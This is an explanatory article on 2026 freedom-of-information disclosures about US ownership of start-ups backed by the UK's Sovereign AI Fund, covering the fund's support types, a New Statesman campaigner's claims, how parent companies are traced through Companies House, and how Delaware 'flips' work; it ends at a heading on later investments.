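# Freedom-of-information disclosures on US ownership in the UK's Sovereign AI Fund

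## The Sovereign AI Fund and the companies it backed

The Sovereign AI Fund, also called Sovereign AI or the Sovereign AI Unit, is a venture capital fund that the UK government launched on 16 April 2026, with up to £500m to invest in young artificial intelligence companies in Britain. Such funds buy small stakes in start-ups. Many of the start-ups will fail, so the funds' returns depend on a few growing enough to cover the losses. Because the state owns this fund, it can also offer companies things that private investors cannot, such as free time on public supercomputers.

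In July 2026 the New Statesman, a British political magazine, published an article about the fund by Tom Darling. His organisation, The New Contract, had obtained answers from the government under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request information held by a public body. Darling reported that more than one in three of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned, and that the government had attached no conditions to the investments. Both claims depend on how "backed" and "owned" are defined.

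### Origins and promises

The plan for the fund goes back to the government's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to TechRound's *UK Government Launch Sovereign AI Unit*, and ministers confirmed it in January 2026. In March, HM Treasury's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* (2026) announced £500m for British AI companies alongside a £2.5bn package for AI and quantum technology. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched the fund a month later at the offices of Wayve, a London self-driving software company.

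The fund was meant to solve an old problem in British technology. *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the fund's strategy, says that promising UK companies have too often had to raise capital abroad. The strategy's two examples of British success are DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and the chip designer Arm, which SoftBank of Japan bought in 2016.

The UK government's launch announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, said Britain had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Ministers promised that early support would keep expertise, decision-making and economic value in the country and make it less reliant on a few foreign technology giants. The fund's slogan for founders is to start here, scale here and win everywhere. The announcement did not promise that British shareholders would own the companies, though the pledge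 to keep decision-making at home comes close.

### Who runs it

James Wise chairs the fund. He is a partner at Balderton, a London venture capital firm, and kept that job when he took the post, ITPro reported in *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. Joséphine Kant, also a venture investor, ran the investment side from the start. Suzanne Ashman, formerly a general partner at the investment firms LocalGlobe and Latitude, joined as managing partner in August 2026 and leads the fund day to day.

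Ministers do not pick the companies. Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, told founders that an investment committee would decide whom to back, free from political interference. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that Ashman's post is a civil service appointment in which ministers had no say. She stands aside from decisions that affect her own interests. In Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026), Wise described the job as venture investing with a mandate to back companies "we believe are national priorities and on commercial terms". These aims can conflict, because a national priority might call for conditions on the money, while commercial terms are usually those that private investors in the same deal accept.

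At launch the fund was part of Kendall's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and immediately abolished DSIT. According to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and the business department took on innovation and science to become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The fact sheet does not mention the fund. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reported that the fund's governance was split between the two departments, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds a post in both. The Cabinet Office seems to lead in practice, since it issued the announcements of new investments in November, one of them jointly with BIST.

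### What the fund gives

Companies can get five kinds of help, and only one of them makes the state a shareholder.

The fund buys equity, or shares, in companies. A typical investment is worth £1m to £10m, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. Tech.eu put the usual investment at £5m to £10m, mostly in seed rounds (a start-up's first outside funding) and Series A rounds (its first large one). Private investors put in money alongside the fund. The government does not publish what it paid for any single company's shares because it considers the figures commercially sensitive, so outsiders can only guess at the size of its stakes.

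Unless the fund invested far more than its usual limit of £10m, it has almost no voting power in at least one company, Isomorphic Labs. The company, which designs medicines with AI, raised $2.1bn in May 2026 from investors that included the fund (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). An investment of £10m, roughly $13.5m at the time, would have been about 0.6% of that round. The fund's share of the company would be even smaller, because the round bought only part of it.

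The fund can give a company up to 1 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip AI developers use to train their models. Renting these chips is among a young AI company's largest costs. The chips are in machines belonging to the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded network that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

The first six recipients shared just over 3 million compute hours, which Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* (2026) estimates were worth about £14m. That is roughly £4.70 an hour, or £2.3m per company on average. A full allowance would be worth nearly £5m, so a compute award can be worth as much as an equity investment. Demand far exceeded supply. By June, more than 200 applicants had asked for over 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious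 AI Startups* (2026), and the government doubled the amount on offer.

Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within one working day, and the fund pays for an initial ten visas for research staff. A later scheme, described in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, also refunds visa costs for companies that have received other kinds of support, including compute.

The fund gives grants for datasets and automated laboratories that AI companies need and nobody has yet built. According to Computer Weekly's *Sovereign AI fund supports Hassabis startup, Isomorphic*, grants run from £1m to £9m, and universities and research organisations can apply as well as companies. At launch the government spoke of a £282m offer for research and development, which included the first call for datasets, but it did not explain how that sum related to the £500m.

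Through public contracts, the government acts as an early customer. It pays a company to develop something that a public service needs, and the company keeps the intellectual property. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) described initial plans for contracts of up to £5m each and £96m in all. The scheme opened on 31 August with £100m. It had grown to £180m by 2 December, when the first two contracts went to the defence company Arondite and to Doubleword, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

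Kendall also said in her launch speech that the fund would pay the legal fees of any start-up it worked with that wanted to "flip" into a UK limited company. A flip places an existing company under a new parent company in another country. British start-ups sometimes flip to the United States because American investors prefer to hold shares in an American company. Kendall's offer covered moves in the other direction, so the government probably expected some of the start-ups it wanted to have foreign parents already.

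### Buying shares and giving computer time

When the fund buys shares in a company, it becomes a part-owner. It can normally vote in proportion to its holding, and if someone later buys the company or it lists on the stock market, the public gets a share of the price. A compute award gives the fund no shares, so the company's ownership doesn't change. The company uses the computing hours and keeps whatever it trains.

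Some of the compute recipients gave the fund a right of first refusal in return. Kendall told the launch audience that the fund had signed five such deals, which require a company to offer it a share in the next funding round before offering one to others. She did not name the companies, but three of her descriptions (AI against Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, defence and security, agents that learn from use) fit Prima Mente, Cosine and Cursive. The government presented these rights as a way for the public to capture value from the computers it had lent. They have value only if the company raises money again and the fund then pays for shares. As ministers described them, the rights concern new investment and give the fund no say over who may buy the company.

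Official counts combine companies given compute with companies in which the fund holds shares. The government counted eight backed companies on 27 April and nine on 12 May, in the UK government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, and most were compute recipients each time. Sovereign AI's jobs page, *Portfolio Careers*, lists only companies in which the fund holds shares. So a statement about the companies the fund had "backed" by early July 2026 covers nine firms, while a statement about its "investments", read literally, covers three. The type of support also affects what American ownership means for the state: if a company has an American parent, giving it compute subsidises a foreign-owned group's research, whereas buying its shares makes the state a minority partner in such a group.

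### The nine companies

These were the companies publicly known to have the fund's backing when Darling's article appeared. The descriptions draw on announcements by the government and the fund.

| Company | Support | Announced | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Equity | 16 April 2026 | Software that lets different types of chip work together on one AI task |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Equity | 27 April 2026 | AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data |
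| Isomorphic Labs | Equity | 12 May 2026 | AI for designing medicines, building on DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold |
| Prima Mente | Compute | 16 April 2026 | Models of biological data, for research into brain diseases |
| Cosine | Compute | 16 April 2026 | Coding agents that run inside a customer's own systems, for defence and regulated industries |
| Cursive | Compute | 16 April 2026 | AI agents that keep improving as people use them |
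| Doubleword | Compute | 16 April 2026 | Software that makes it cheaper to run AI models once they are trained |
| Twig Bio | Compute | 16 April 2026 | A model for designing microbes that manufacture ingredients |
| Odyssey | Compute | 16 April 2026 | "World models", which learn to simulate physical surroundings |

The companies range from ventures founded by prominent researchers to small firms for which a few hundred thousand GPU hours could decide whether they can train a large model at all. David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence, led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, and Demis Hassabis, the founder of Isomorphic Labs, won a Nobel Prize for work on AlphaFold. The British Business Bank, a separate state-owned lender and investor, also took a stake in Ineffable.

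The number of companies backed by the fund rose from nine to ten on 20 July, when CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to design new materials, announced a $450m round with the fund among the investors. The chip designer OLIX followed on 30 July, bringing the official count to five equity investments and eleven companies, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. The fund backed three more companies in November. Potential Sciences, which simulates chemistry for drug design, received both equity investment and compute. Fractile, another chip designer, raised over £500m at a valuation above £5bn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Agon builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI. By early December, the fund had made at least eight equity investments and backed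 at least fourteen companies.

In October the new chancellor, John Healey, gave the fund a further £60m and added a new field, AI for robotics and manufacturing (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

### What it means to own a company

A company that holds enough shares in another to control it, normally more than half of the votes, is the parent, and the company it controls is its subsidiary. The parent may have a parent of its own, and the company at the top of the chain is the ultimate parent. Here, a company is US-owned when its ultimate parent is based in the United States.

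Outsiders can learn little about a company's ownership from its name. OLIX's holding company, for example, is named Bletchley Industries, after the British wartime codebreaking centre.

The test also doesn't measure where a company's people or money come from. Suppose two researchers in Cambridge register a company in England, and a year later make it a subsidiary of a new Delaware company to please an American investor. The business now counts as US-owned, even though the staff are still in Cambridge and the founders may still hold most of the shares, now in the Delaware company. Suppose another English company never reorganises but sells 60% of its shares to five American funds, none of which holds enough to control it alone. It counts as British because it has no parent company and is therefore its own ultimate parent.

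## What the freedom-of-information answers said

In *Who owns the future?*, a signed opinion piece published online by the New Statesman on 7 July 2026, Darling wrote that FOI responses showed "more than one in three of the companies backed through the Sovereign AI Fund" to be US-owned. His organisation was publishing the responses that day, just under two weeks before Burnham became prime minister. Darling also wrote that the government had "attached no conditions to these investments", and concluded that the state was therefore "helpless" to stop the companies from moving abroad or selling themselves to a technology giant. The article's new evidence about the fund is limited to the one sentence containing these claims. Most of the article argues that Britain depends too heavily on American technology companies and should use its public money, contracts and data to build alternatives.

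Darling is the founder and executive director of The New Contract, which campaigns for a fair AI transition in the UK, according to the New Statesman's *Tom Darling* page. He was therefore using his own group's evidence to support its case, while the Financial Times was reporting that Burnham's team planned a "reset" of AI policy. That is a reason to read his wording closely, but a weaker reason to doubt the underlying facts, because they came from DSIT, the department whose policy he was attacking, which had no motive to make its own fund look careless.

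No public copy of the answers has turned up. Darling's article doesn't quote the questions or the replies. It also doesn't name the US-owned companies, give their number, or explain how the department interpreted "owned".

The Citizens, a British group that reports and campaigns on technology and democracy, later gave more detail from FOI answers about the fund. By its account, four of nine backed companies had ultimate parents in the United States, and one company was itself based there, with a research hub in London. DSIT confirmed that it had set no binding conditions on UK jobs, tax residency or the location of intellectual property. The department also thought it probably could not recover its support if a company left the country or changed owners.

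### Four of nine

The total of nine matches a minister's answer to Parliament on 8 June 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*, which counted three equity investments and "6 more compute offers". The public total was nine only from 12 May to 20 July, so The Citizens' figure describes the fund during those ten weeks.

With nine companies, Darling's "more than one in three" is true only if at least four are US-owned, since three would be exactly a third. Four of nine is 44%, so the phrase is oddly modest for a campaigner, who could have written "more than four in ten" or "nearly half".

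If the total was eight companies, three US-owned ones would make 37.5%, which fits "more than one in three" better than four of nine does. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* gave the total as eight in late April. An FOI answer covers the records a public body held when it received the request, so a request from early May could have produced a list of eight companies even if the reply came in June. If the ninth company was US-owned, three of eight would then have become four of nine, and Darling and The Citizens would both be right. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and it matters mainly because Darling did not write "four of nine" and it is a mistake to read that figure into his article.

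With so few companies, reclassifying one changes the share by 11 percentage points. Removing one from the list of four lowers the share to 33%, which is no longer "more than one in three", and adding one raises it to 56%, a majority. A disagreement about a single borderline case could cause a change that large, and the company based in the United States with a research hub in London is an obvious candidate. It counts as US-owned on the ultimate-parent test, but someone counting *British* companies with American owners might leave it out altogether because it was American to begin with.

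The share also went out of date quickly, since the fund had backed at least fourteen companies by early December. If none of the five new companies was US-owned, the share had fallen to four of fourteen, or 29%. If one was, the share was 36%, just high enough to keep Darling's phrase true.

The figure of four in nine is a share of companies, and outsiders can't convert it into a share of the money while the size of each equity investment stays secret. As a rough illustration, suppose the six compute awards, worth about £14m in total, were equal in size, and each of the three equity investments was at the usual maximum of £10m. The US-owned companies would have received about 21% of the support if all four got only compute, and about 73% if three of them got the equity investments and the fourth got compute.

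The count also doesn't measure American investment in general, since the other five companies could have had many American shareholders without having an American parent.

### How a request works

Anyone in any country can make an FOI request without giving a reason. The request must be in writing, give a name and an address for the reply, and describe the information wanted. Section 1 of the Freedom of Information Act requires the public body to say whether it holds the information and, if it does, to hand it over. The body normally has 20 working days to respond. A central government department can refuse if finding the material would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of staff time.

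Freedom-of-information law covers recorded information, such as emails, contracts, spreadsheets and minutes. A public body has to search its records, but it does not have to form an opinion, explain a decision or create a new document. DSIT's view that it was unlikely to recover its support was therefore either already in its records or added to the reply voluntarily by an official. If it was already in the records, the department had considered the risk of companies leaving while it was setting up the fund or soon afterwards.

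The Act also contains exemptions, some absolute and others subject to a public interest test. The commercial interests exemption in section 43(2) is subject to the test. It covers information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, the commercial interests of anyone, including the public body itself. "Likely" means a real and significant risk. Under the public interest test, the body must still release the information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater than the public interest in releasing it.

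Weighing the public interest takes time, and the Act allows an extension for it. A reply from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), released by coincidence on the day Darling's article appeared, is a typical example. The ONR told the requester on 9 June that it needed longer to consider the public interest. Four weeks later the ONR (2026) confirmed that it held the information and sent three documents (a presentation, a list of attendees and a funding proposal) with some contents withheld. Partial disclosure is common. A requester who thinks the body has held back too much can ask it to review the decision, then complain to the information regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal.

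An FOI answer is good evidence of what a department had on file at a particular date. Officials reply on the department's behalf, and it is a criminal offence to destroy or conceal a record to keep it from someone entitled to see it. There is little reason to doubt a department when it confirms something awkward about itself, as DSIT did here.

A freedom-of-information answer is weaker evidence about anything outside the department's files. DSIT must have learned who owned the companies from the companies themselves, its own checks before the awards or public registers, and any of these could have been out of date by the time it replied. The answer also depends on what the requester asked. A reply about conditions on jobs, tax and intellectual property could leave out other protections in the contract. If a department replies that it holds no information on some point, that shows only that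 it has no record, and the company's lawyers may have one.

### What the government withheld

After Burnham abolished DSIT, questions about the fund went to a different department. In an October 2026 answer, the government withheld information about investments it had not yet announced, as well as the value and terms of its investments.

Disclosing a deal before it is signed could hurt the company. If the funding round then collapsed, the company would seem to have lost state backing and would find other investors harder to persuade. The secrecy is also temporary, because the government announces the deal once it closes. The refusal suggests that some deals were under way in October. On 11 November the Cabinet Office announced the investment in Fractile, and two more companies followed that month, but no public information shows whether any of the three was among the deals withheld.

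The argument about values is more mixed. If the fund disclosed that it had paid £5m for 1% of a company, the company's competitors and next investors could work out that it was worth £500m, and they would use the figure. But companies often publish their own valuations. Fractile's was above £5bn, so disclosing what the fund paid would have revealed little more than the size of the state's holding, which would be under 0.2% if the fund had kept to its usual £10m limit. In such cases the commercial harm looks small, and the public has a fair interest in knowing how much of its money went into the company.

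The terms matter most for Darling's second claim. The government's best argument for secrecy is that publishing what it conceded to one founder would lead the next to ask for the same. But publishing the terms would also show whether the public got anything for its money besides shares, such as a right to see company accounts, a seat on the board, or a veto over certain decisions. While the terms stay secret, outsiders know only some of the conditions that DSIT chose not to set.

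### The claim about conditions

Darling's claim of "no conditions" is broader than The Citizens' report, which said there were no *binding* conditions on three named subjects. His claim isn't quite right, because five compute recipients gave the fund rights of first refusal, which are conditions in that they oblige a company to do something in return for support. Computer Weekly had mentioned these rights in April. Darling may have meant only the equity deals by "these investments", but earlier in the same sentence he counted every backed company, and most of those had received compute.

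The narrower version supports most of his argument. A right of first refusal does not keep a laboratory in Britain. Jobs, tax and intellectual property are much of what a country can lose when a start-up moves abroad, and DSIT confirmed that no contract required the companies to keep any of the three in Britain. A company could have accepted publicly funded computing time and moved its research to California months later without breaking any condition on those points.

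DSIT's view was that it could probably not recover its support, but what recovery means depends on the kind of support. A company can't return computing hours it has used, so the state could only ask for their value in cash, which would normally require a term in the contract. A buyer would ordinarily have to pay for the fund's shares, perhaps at a large profit to the state. A sale could therefore help the public accounts even if it hurt the aim of keeping technology in Britain, and The Citizens' summary doesn't separate these two effects.

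"Helpless" is Darling's own inference and the weakest part of the sentence. The FOI answers, as The Citizens described them, concern what the fund wrote into its agreements. The state also has powers under general law that apply whether or not a company has taken public money, including the power to review some takeovers on national security grounds. Answers about contract terms can't show that those powers are missing or useless.

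In the answer of 8 June, a month before the article appeared, the minister told Parliament that the fund was meant to help strategically important companies "start, scale and remain anchored in the UK". The minister added that its purpose was to give Britain more resilience, choice and influence, not to seek total self-sufficiency or turn away from trusted international partners. On that view, an American parent is not in itself a failure, provided the company's work stays in Britain. But the promise to keep companies anchored is about where they will be in future, and DSIT's agreements did not require them to keep jobs, tax residency or intellectual property in the country.

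## Which of the backed companies are US-owned

Filings and company statements identify three of the four US-owned companies with reasonable confidence: Isomorphic Labs, which received equity, and Cosine and Odyssey, which received compute. The fourth is probably one of five smaller companies (Callosum, Prima Mente, Cursive, Doubleword and Twig Bio), but there is little evidence about who owns them.

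Isomorphic was the ninth company the fund backed, which supports the guess that Darling's figure came from an earlier list of eight.

### How to trace a parent company

British companies must tell Companies House, the public company register, about any person or company that holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, or that can appoint or remove most of their board. The register lists both people and companies as "persons with significant control" and gives their holdings in bands, the highest being 75% or more.

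The register does not reliably reveal American parents. A parent company belongs on it only if the parent is British or has shares trading on certain stock exchanges. A private corporation in Delaware, the American state where most US start-ups incorporate, meets neither condition. Its British subsidiary is supposed to name any individual who holds a majority stake in the corporation or, if no individual does, report that it has no registrable controller. So a London company wholly owned by a Delaware corporation that three founders own equally can lawfully show no owner. Many subsidiaries name the Delaware parent anyway.

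Annual accounts are often better evidence. A company that files full accounts has to name its parent and whoever ultimately controls it. But small companies can publish less, and a new private company has 21 months from its creation to file its first accounts. A yearly "confirmation statement" lists shareholders, but it can be many months behind a funding round. Ownership usually can't be traced past a Delaware company, because the state does not publish the shareholders of private corporations.

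### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis founded Isomorphic in 2021 as a company within Alphabet, the American parent of Google. Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a December 2025 company profile based on official filings, lists Alphabet Inc. as the only person with significant control. Unlike a private American parent, Alphabet belongs on the register of people with significant control because its shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

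The board, which does not include Hassabis, also looks like that of a subsidiary. Its two directors are an American lawyer who also holds a post at DeepMind Holdings and an Irish executive who also holds one at Fitbit, the fitness-tracker maker that Google bought in 2021. Companies House's *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* shows that no officer resigned between the company's creation and May 2024.

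*Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a May 2026 profile on the rival data site CorpSignals, contradicts this. It lists no owners and suggests that every holding is below the reporting threshold. If that were true, Alphabet would have gone from being the sole controller to owning less than a quarter of the company in about five months.

Outside investors have certainly diluted Alphabet's stake in Isomorphic Labs to some extent. Endole lists a single shareholder, but that entry dates from a confirmation statement of February 2025. Isomorphic raised its first outside money, $600m, a month later, and Endole also lists a share issue dated 31 March 2025. The $2.1bn round followed in May 2026. According to SignalBase, a funding-news site, Thrive Capital of New York led it, with Alphabet, GV, MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore, CapitalG and the fund. Thrive was already a shareholder, as its founder Joshua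 Kushner made clear in Isomorphic's announcement. GV and CapitalG both invest Alphabet's money, so three of the seven named investors were adding to the Alphabet group's holding.

A rough calculation suggests that Alphabet was unlikely to lose control of Isomorphic in the May round. Suppose outsiders already held 20% of the company and then bought every new share in the $2.1bn round. Alphabet's 80% would have fallen below half only if Isomorphic was valued at less than $3.5bn before the investment, which would mean selling more than 37% of the company in one round. Its stake would have fallen below the 25% reporting threshold only at a valuation under about $1bn, and companies rarely raise more than twice their valuation. The real dilution must have been smaller, because Alphabet and its two investment arms were among the buyers.

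CorpSignals' blank entry therefore more likely reflects a gap in its data than a change of control. Alphabet's exact share after the May round will be clearer once Isomorphic files its next confirmation statement, due in early 2027.

Isomorphic does most of its work in London. Its British company had 125 employees in 2024, up from 71 the year before, according to Endole. Isomorphic is an American subsidiary with a British head office and a British founder, and it is the only one of the three identified companies in which the state holds shares.

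### Cosine and Odyssey

Cosine, whose coding agents run inside a customer's own systems, was originally called Buildt. In early 2023 its founders joined Y Combinator, a Californian accelerator that gives very young companies money and advice in return for shares. Companies House's *Company Overview for BUILDT AI LIMITED* lists a single controller, Buildt Inc., a Delaware corporation with at least 75% of the votes and the right to appoint or remove directors. Buildt Inc. has been the controller since 19 December 2022, more than three years before the fund existed.

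The entry doesn't mention Cosine, so the link depends on the earlier name. The compute award could also have gone to another company in the same group. The entry shows who owns the British company but not who owns Buildt Inc., which may belong mostly to Cosine's British founders, to American investors, or to a mixture of the two.

The UK government's launch announcement described Cosine in the most patriotic terms of the six compute recipients, promising AI "developed, deployed and operated under full UK control". Its co-founder Yang Li said the award would help Britain stop "renting its AI future from abroad". Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that in June Cosine recruited BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large firms to help design Lumen Sovereign, a model it planned to train on Isambard-AI. Three of the firms that signed up, Thales UK,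 Leonardo UK and Telefónica Tech, are parts of French, Italian and Spanish groups respectively.

This could all be true, since British engineers can build a model on British computers and run it on a British bank's servers while a Delaware corporation appoints the directors. But the example shows how little official descriptions reveal about ownership. Someone who had read only the launch announcement would probably have thought Cosine the least likely of the companies to be American.

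Odyssey is easier to identify because it is the only company for which the launch announcement mentions American operations. The government says Odyssey's British founders, Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke, keep "a significant UK team and research presence alongside its California operations". This closely matches The Citizens' description of a company based in the United States with a research hub in London.

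The Citizens' account doesn't make clear whether Odyssey was one of the four American companies or a fifth. If DSIT counted it separately, five of the nine companies were American, and two of them are still unidentified.

### The other six

Ineffable Intelligence is the least likely of the remaining companies to be US-owned. CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*, from around the end of May 2026, lists one controller, a UK-resident individual with 75% or more. This is presumably David Silver, whom Sovereign AI (2026) names as the company's founder and leader. Ineffable issued new shares in March, April and May, but its controller's entry did not change.

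Even that doesn't completely rule out an American parent. If Silver owned most of a private Delaware corporation that owned Ineffable, the look-through rule would produce the same entry. But no other evidence suggests this, and a British resident has the majority in either case.

Callosum has its headquarters in London, and its founders, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, did their doctorates at Cambridge. Tech.eu's deal database lists it as a UK company and puts the round in which the fund invested at €86m. But the database also lists Isomorphic as a UK company, so it evidently records where a company has its head office, and Callosum's entry would be the same if it had a Delaware parent.

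The public evidence on the other four companies is mostly about their people and projects. Cursive's founders left Google DeepMind. One of them, Talfan Evans, said the compute award would let the company develop and scale its work from the UK. Doubleword's co-founder Meryem Arik and Twig Bio's founder Russ Tucker said similar things about building in Britain. Prima Mente works with Oxford, Imperial College London and Edinburgh.

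The government wrote that the award to Prima Mente "helps anchor more of that cutting-edge work" in Britain. The word "more" could mean that some of the work happened elsewhere. This makes Prima Mente a slightly better candidate for the fourth company than the others, but the evidence is weak, and Cosine's case is a reason not to read much into press-office wording.

| Company | Support | Ultimate parent | Where people work |
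|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | Equity | Alphabet Inc., United States | Mainly London |
| Cosine | Compute | Buildt Inc., United States, if the link through the old name holds | UK |
| Odyssey | Compute | In the United States, judging by The Citizens' description | California and the UK |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Equity | Probably none above the British company | UK |
| Callosum | Equity | Not established | London |
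| Prima Mente | Compute | Not established | UK, perhaps elsewhere too |
| Cursive | Compute | Not established | UK |
| Doubleword | Compute | Not established | UK |
| Twig Bio | Compute | Not established | UK |

Knowing three of the names narrows the estimate of how much public support went to US-owned companies. This estimate again assumes that each equity investment was £10m and that the six compute awards shared £14m equally. If the fourth US-owned company received compute, the four companies got about 39% of the support, and more than half of that went to Isomorphic. If the fourth was Callosum, they got about 56%. The real share could be well outside this range.

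### Why British start-ups acquire Delaware parents

American investors and their lawyers know Delaware company law. The state has a specialist business court, and the standard contracts that American funds use are written for Delaware corporations. A fund that makes dozens of small investments a year has little reason to pay lawyers to study English company law for one of them.

Tax also matters, because a generous American relief on gains from shares in small companies applies only to shares in American corporations. Americans who own part of a foreign start-up can also face extra reporting requirements, and sometimes punitive tax if much of the start-up's income is interest on money it has raised but not yet spent.

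Accelerators make these preferences a requirement. Y Combinator invests only through parent companies in a short list of countries, which excludes the UK. British founders who win a place must therefore add a new parent company above their existing one or start with an American parent. Cosine seems to have done the latter, since Buildt Inc. was in place weeks before the programme started.

According to Travers Smith, a London law firm, America attracts companies because it has more capital, larger markets and Silicon Valley. The firm thinks Britain has enough money for a company's first funding round but not enough for its later growth. A founder who expects to need American money in three years may accept an American parent company now, because reorganising is cheaper while the company has few shareholders and a low valuation.

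### A flip, step by step

Fenland Ltd, an invented company, has an office in Cambridge. Its British founders hold 800,000 shares, and British angel investors (individuals who put their own money into start-ups) hold 200,000.

The founders' lawyers first register a new corporation, Fenland Inc., in Delaware. It needs an agent there who can accept legal papers, but no office or staff. The British register lists Buildt Inc. at 1209 Orange Street in Wilmington, which is the office of one such agent and the legal address of hundreds of thousands of companies.

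Fenland Inc. then offers to swap the shareholders' Fenland Ltd shares for new Fenland Inc. shares, one for one. Every shareholder has to sign, unless the company's rules let a majority force the rest to accept. The founders usually ask the British tax authority to confirm beforehand that it won't treat the swap as a sale, because otherwise they risk a tax bill without having received any cash. Matching each person's old and new holdings also helps the company avoid stamp duty, the British tax on share transfers.

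After the swap, Fenland Inc. owns all of Fenland Ltd, and Fenland Ltd's former shareholders own Fenland Inc. The company replaces its employees' share options with options over the American shares. An American fund can then buy 250,000 new shares in Fenland Inc., which passes the money to Fenland Ltd in Cambridge.

The table compares Fenland with Marsh Ltd, another invented company, which never flipped. Marsh has sold 150,000 shares to each of five American funds.

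| | Fenland before the flip | Fenland after the flip | Fenland after the US investment | Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British founders | 800,000 (80%) | 800,000 (80%) | 800,000 (64%) | 400,000 (32%) |
| British angel investors | 200,000 (20%) | 200,000 (20%) | 200,000 (16%) | 100,000 (8%) |
| US funds | 0 | 0 | 250,000 (20%) | 750,000 (60%) |
| Total shares | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 | 1,250,000 |
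| Ultimate parent | Fenland Ltd, England | Fenland Inc., Delaware | Fenland Inc., Delaware | Marsh Ltd, England |
| Counts as US-owned? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Fenland becomes US-owned at the swap, before any American has invested. British people still hold 80% of the group after the American fund invests. Marsh stays British although Americans hold most of it. Marsh's five funds can remove the founders from the board if they vote together. The single fund in Fenland can't do that with its 20%, though it would probably negotiate a veto over a sale or a new share issue, as venture investors in both countries usually do.

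Very little changes in Cambridge. Fenland Ltd still employs the staff, rents the office, files accounts at Companies House and pays British tax on its profits. It normally keeps its patents and code too, unless the founders move them to the parent.

The legal changes happen at the parent company, Fenland Inc. Delaware law now governs its shareholders' rights and its directors' duties. It has to file American tax returns, and if its directors really run it from Cambridge, it can also be tax-resident in Britain. A buyer of the group buys Fenland Inc., so the whole business can be sold without transferring any shares in the British company.

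### The offer to reverse it

Kendall offered to pay the legal fees for start-ups to switch to a UK parent company, but she did not make having one a condition of support.

In a reverse flip, the founders register a new British company, and the shareholders of the Delaware corporation swap their shares for shares in the new company. The American corporation may remain as an intermediate subsidiary, but the parent company is now British, so the group no longer counts as US-owned.

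Legal fees may be the smaller part of the cost. American tax law is meant to stop companies from moving abroad only on paper. If the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, the United States generally still taxes that parent as an American company. Groups are exempt if they have substantial business in the new country, which broadly means at least a quarter of their staff, pay, assets and income. A start-up with its laboratory in Britain might qualify if its customers were also there, but might not if it sold mostly to Americans. The American investors would also have to agree, and some of them chose the Delaware structure for their own tax reasons.

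The offer suits Cosine best, if its founders still control Buildt Inc. and its investors are willing. Odyssey could also flip on paper, but its Californian operations would stay where they are. A flip makes no sense for Isomorphic, because its parent, Alphabet, is one of the world's largest companies, not a shell set up by Isomorphic's founders. Isomorphic could become British-owned only if Alphabet sold most of its shares in the company or otherwise gave up control.

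### The nine under three tests

The Citizens reported US ownership based on each company's ultimate parent. Counting by who holds most of the shares or where most people work gives different results.

| Test | United States | Elsewhere, mostly the UK | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the ultimate parent, by DSIT's count | 4, of which 3 are identifiable | 5 | 0 |
| Country of the majority shareholders | 1 (Isomorphic) | 1 (Ineffable) | 7 |
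| Main place of work | 1 (Odyssey) | 7 | 1 (Prima Mente) |

The shareholder test comes closest to what most people mean by ownership, but it can hardly be applied using public records. Cosine's American parent holds at least 75% of the British company, but the test depends on who owns the parent, and Delaware doesn't publish their names. For Callosum, Cursive and the others, someone would have to buy or download every confirmation statement, add up the holdings and find out where each investment fund is based. The count would also depend on how far up the chain they traced ownership, since a London fund may be investing the savings of American pension schemes, and Alphabet itself has British shareholders.

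Almost all the companies are British if judged by where their staff work. Odyssey is the only probable exception, though the government has called its UK team significant. Sovereign AI described all six compute recipients as companies "in the UK". These classifications are based mostly on statements by the companies and the government. Few published headcounts support them, apart from Isomorphic's figure of 125 employees, which covers only the British company.

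None of the nine companies is clearly American on all three tests. Isomorphic has an American parent and American majority owners but works mainly in London. Odyssey has an American parent and seems to be run from California, but its shareholders are unknown. Cosine has an American parent, but the record doesn't show that it is American in any other way. "US-owned" is therefore accurate for all three in the sense that DSIT apparently used. However, a reader of Darling's article might reasonably have thought that four of the nine belonged to American businesses, which is certain only for Isomorphic.

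### The investments since July

The fund later invested in companies based mainly in Britain, often in large rounds. A dash means the figure is not established.

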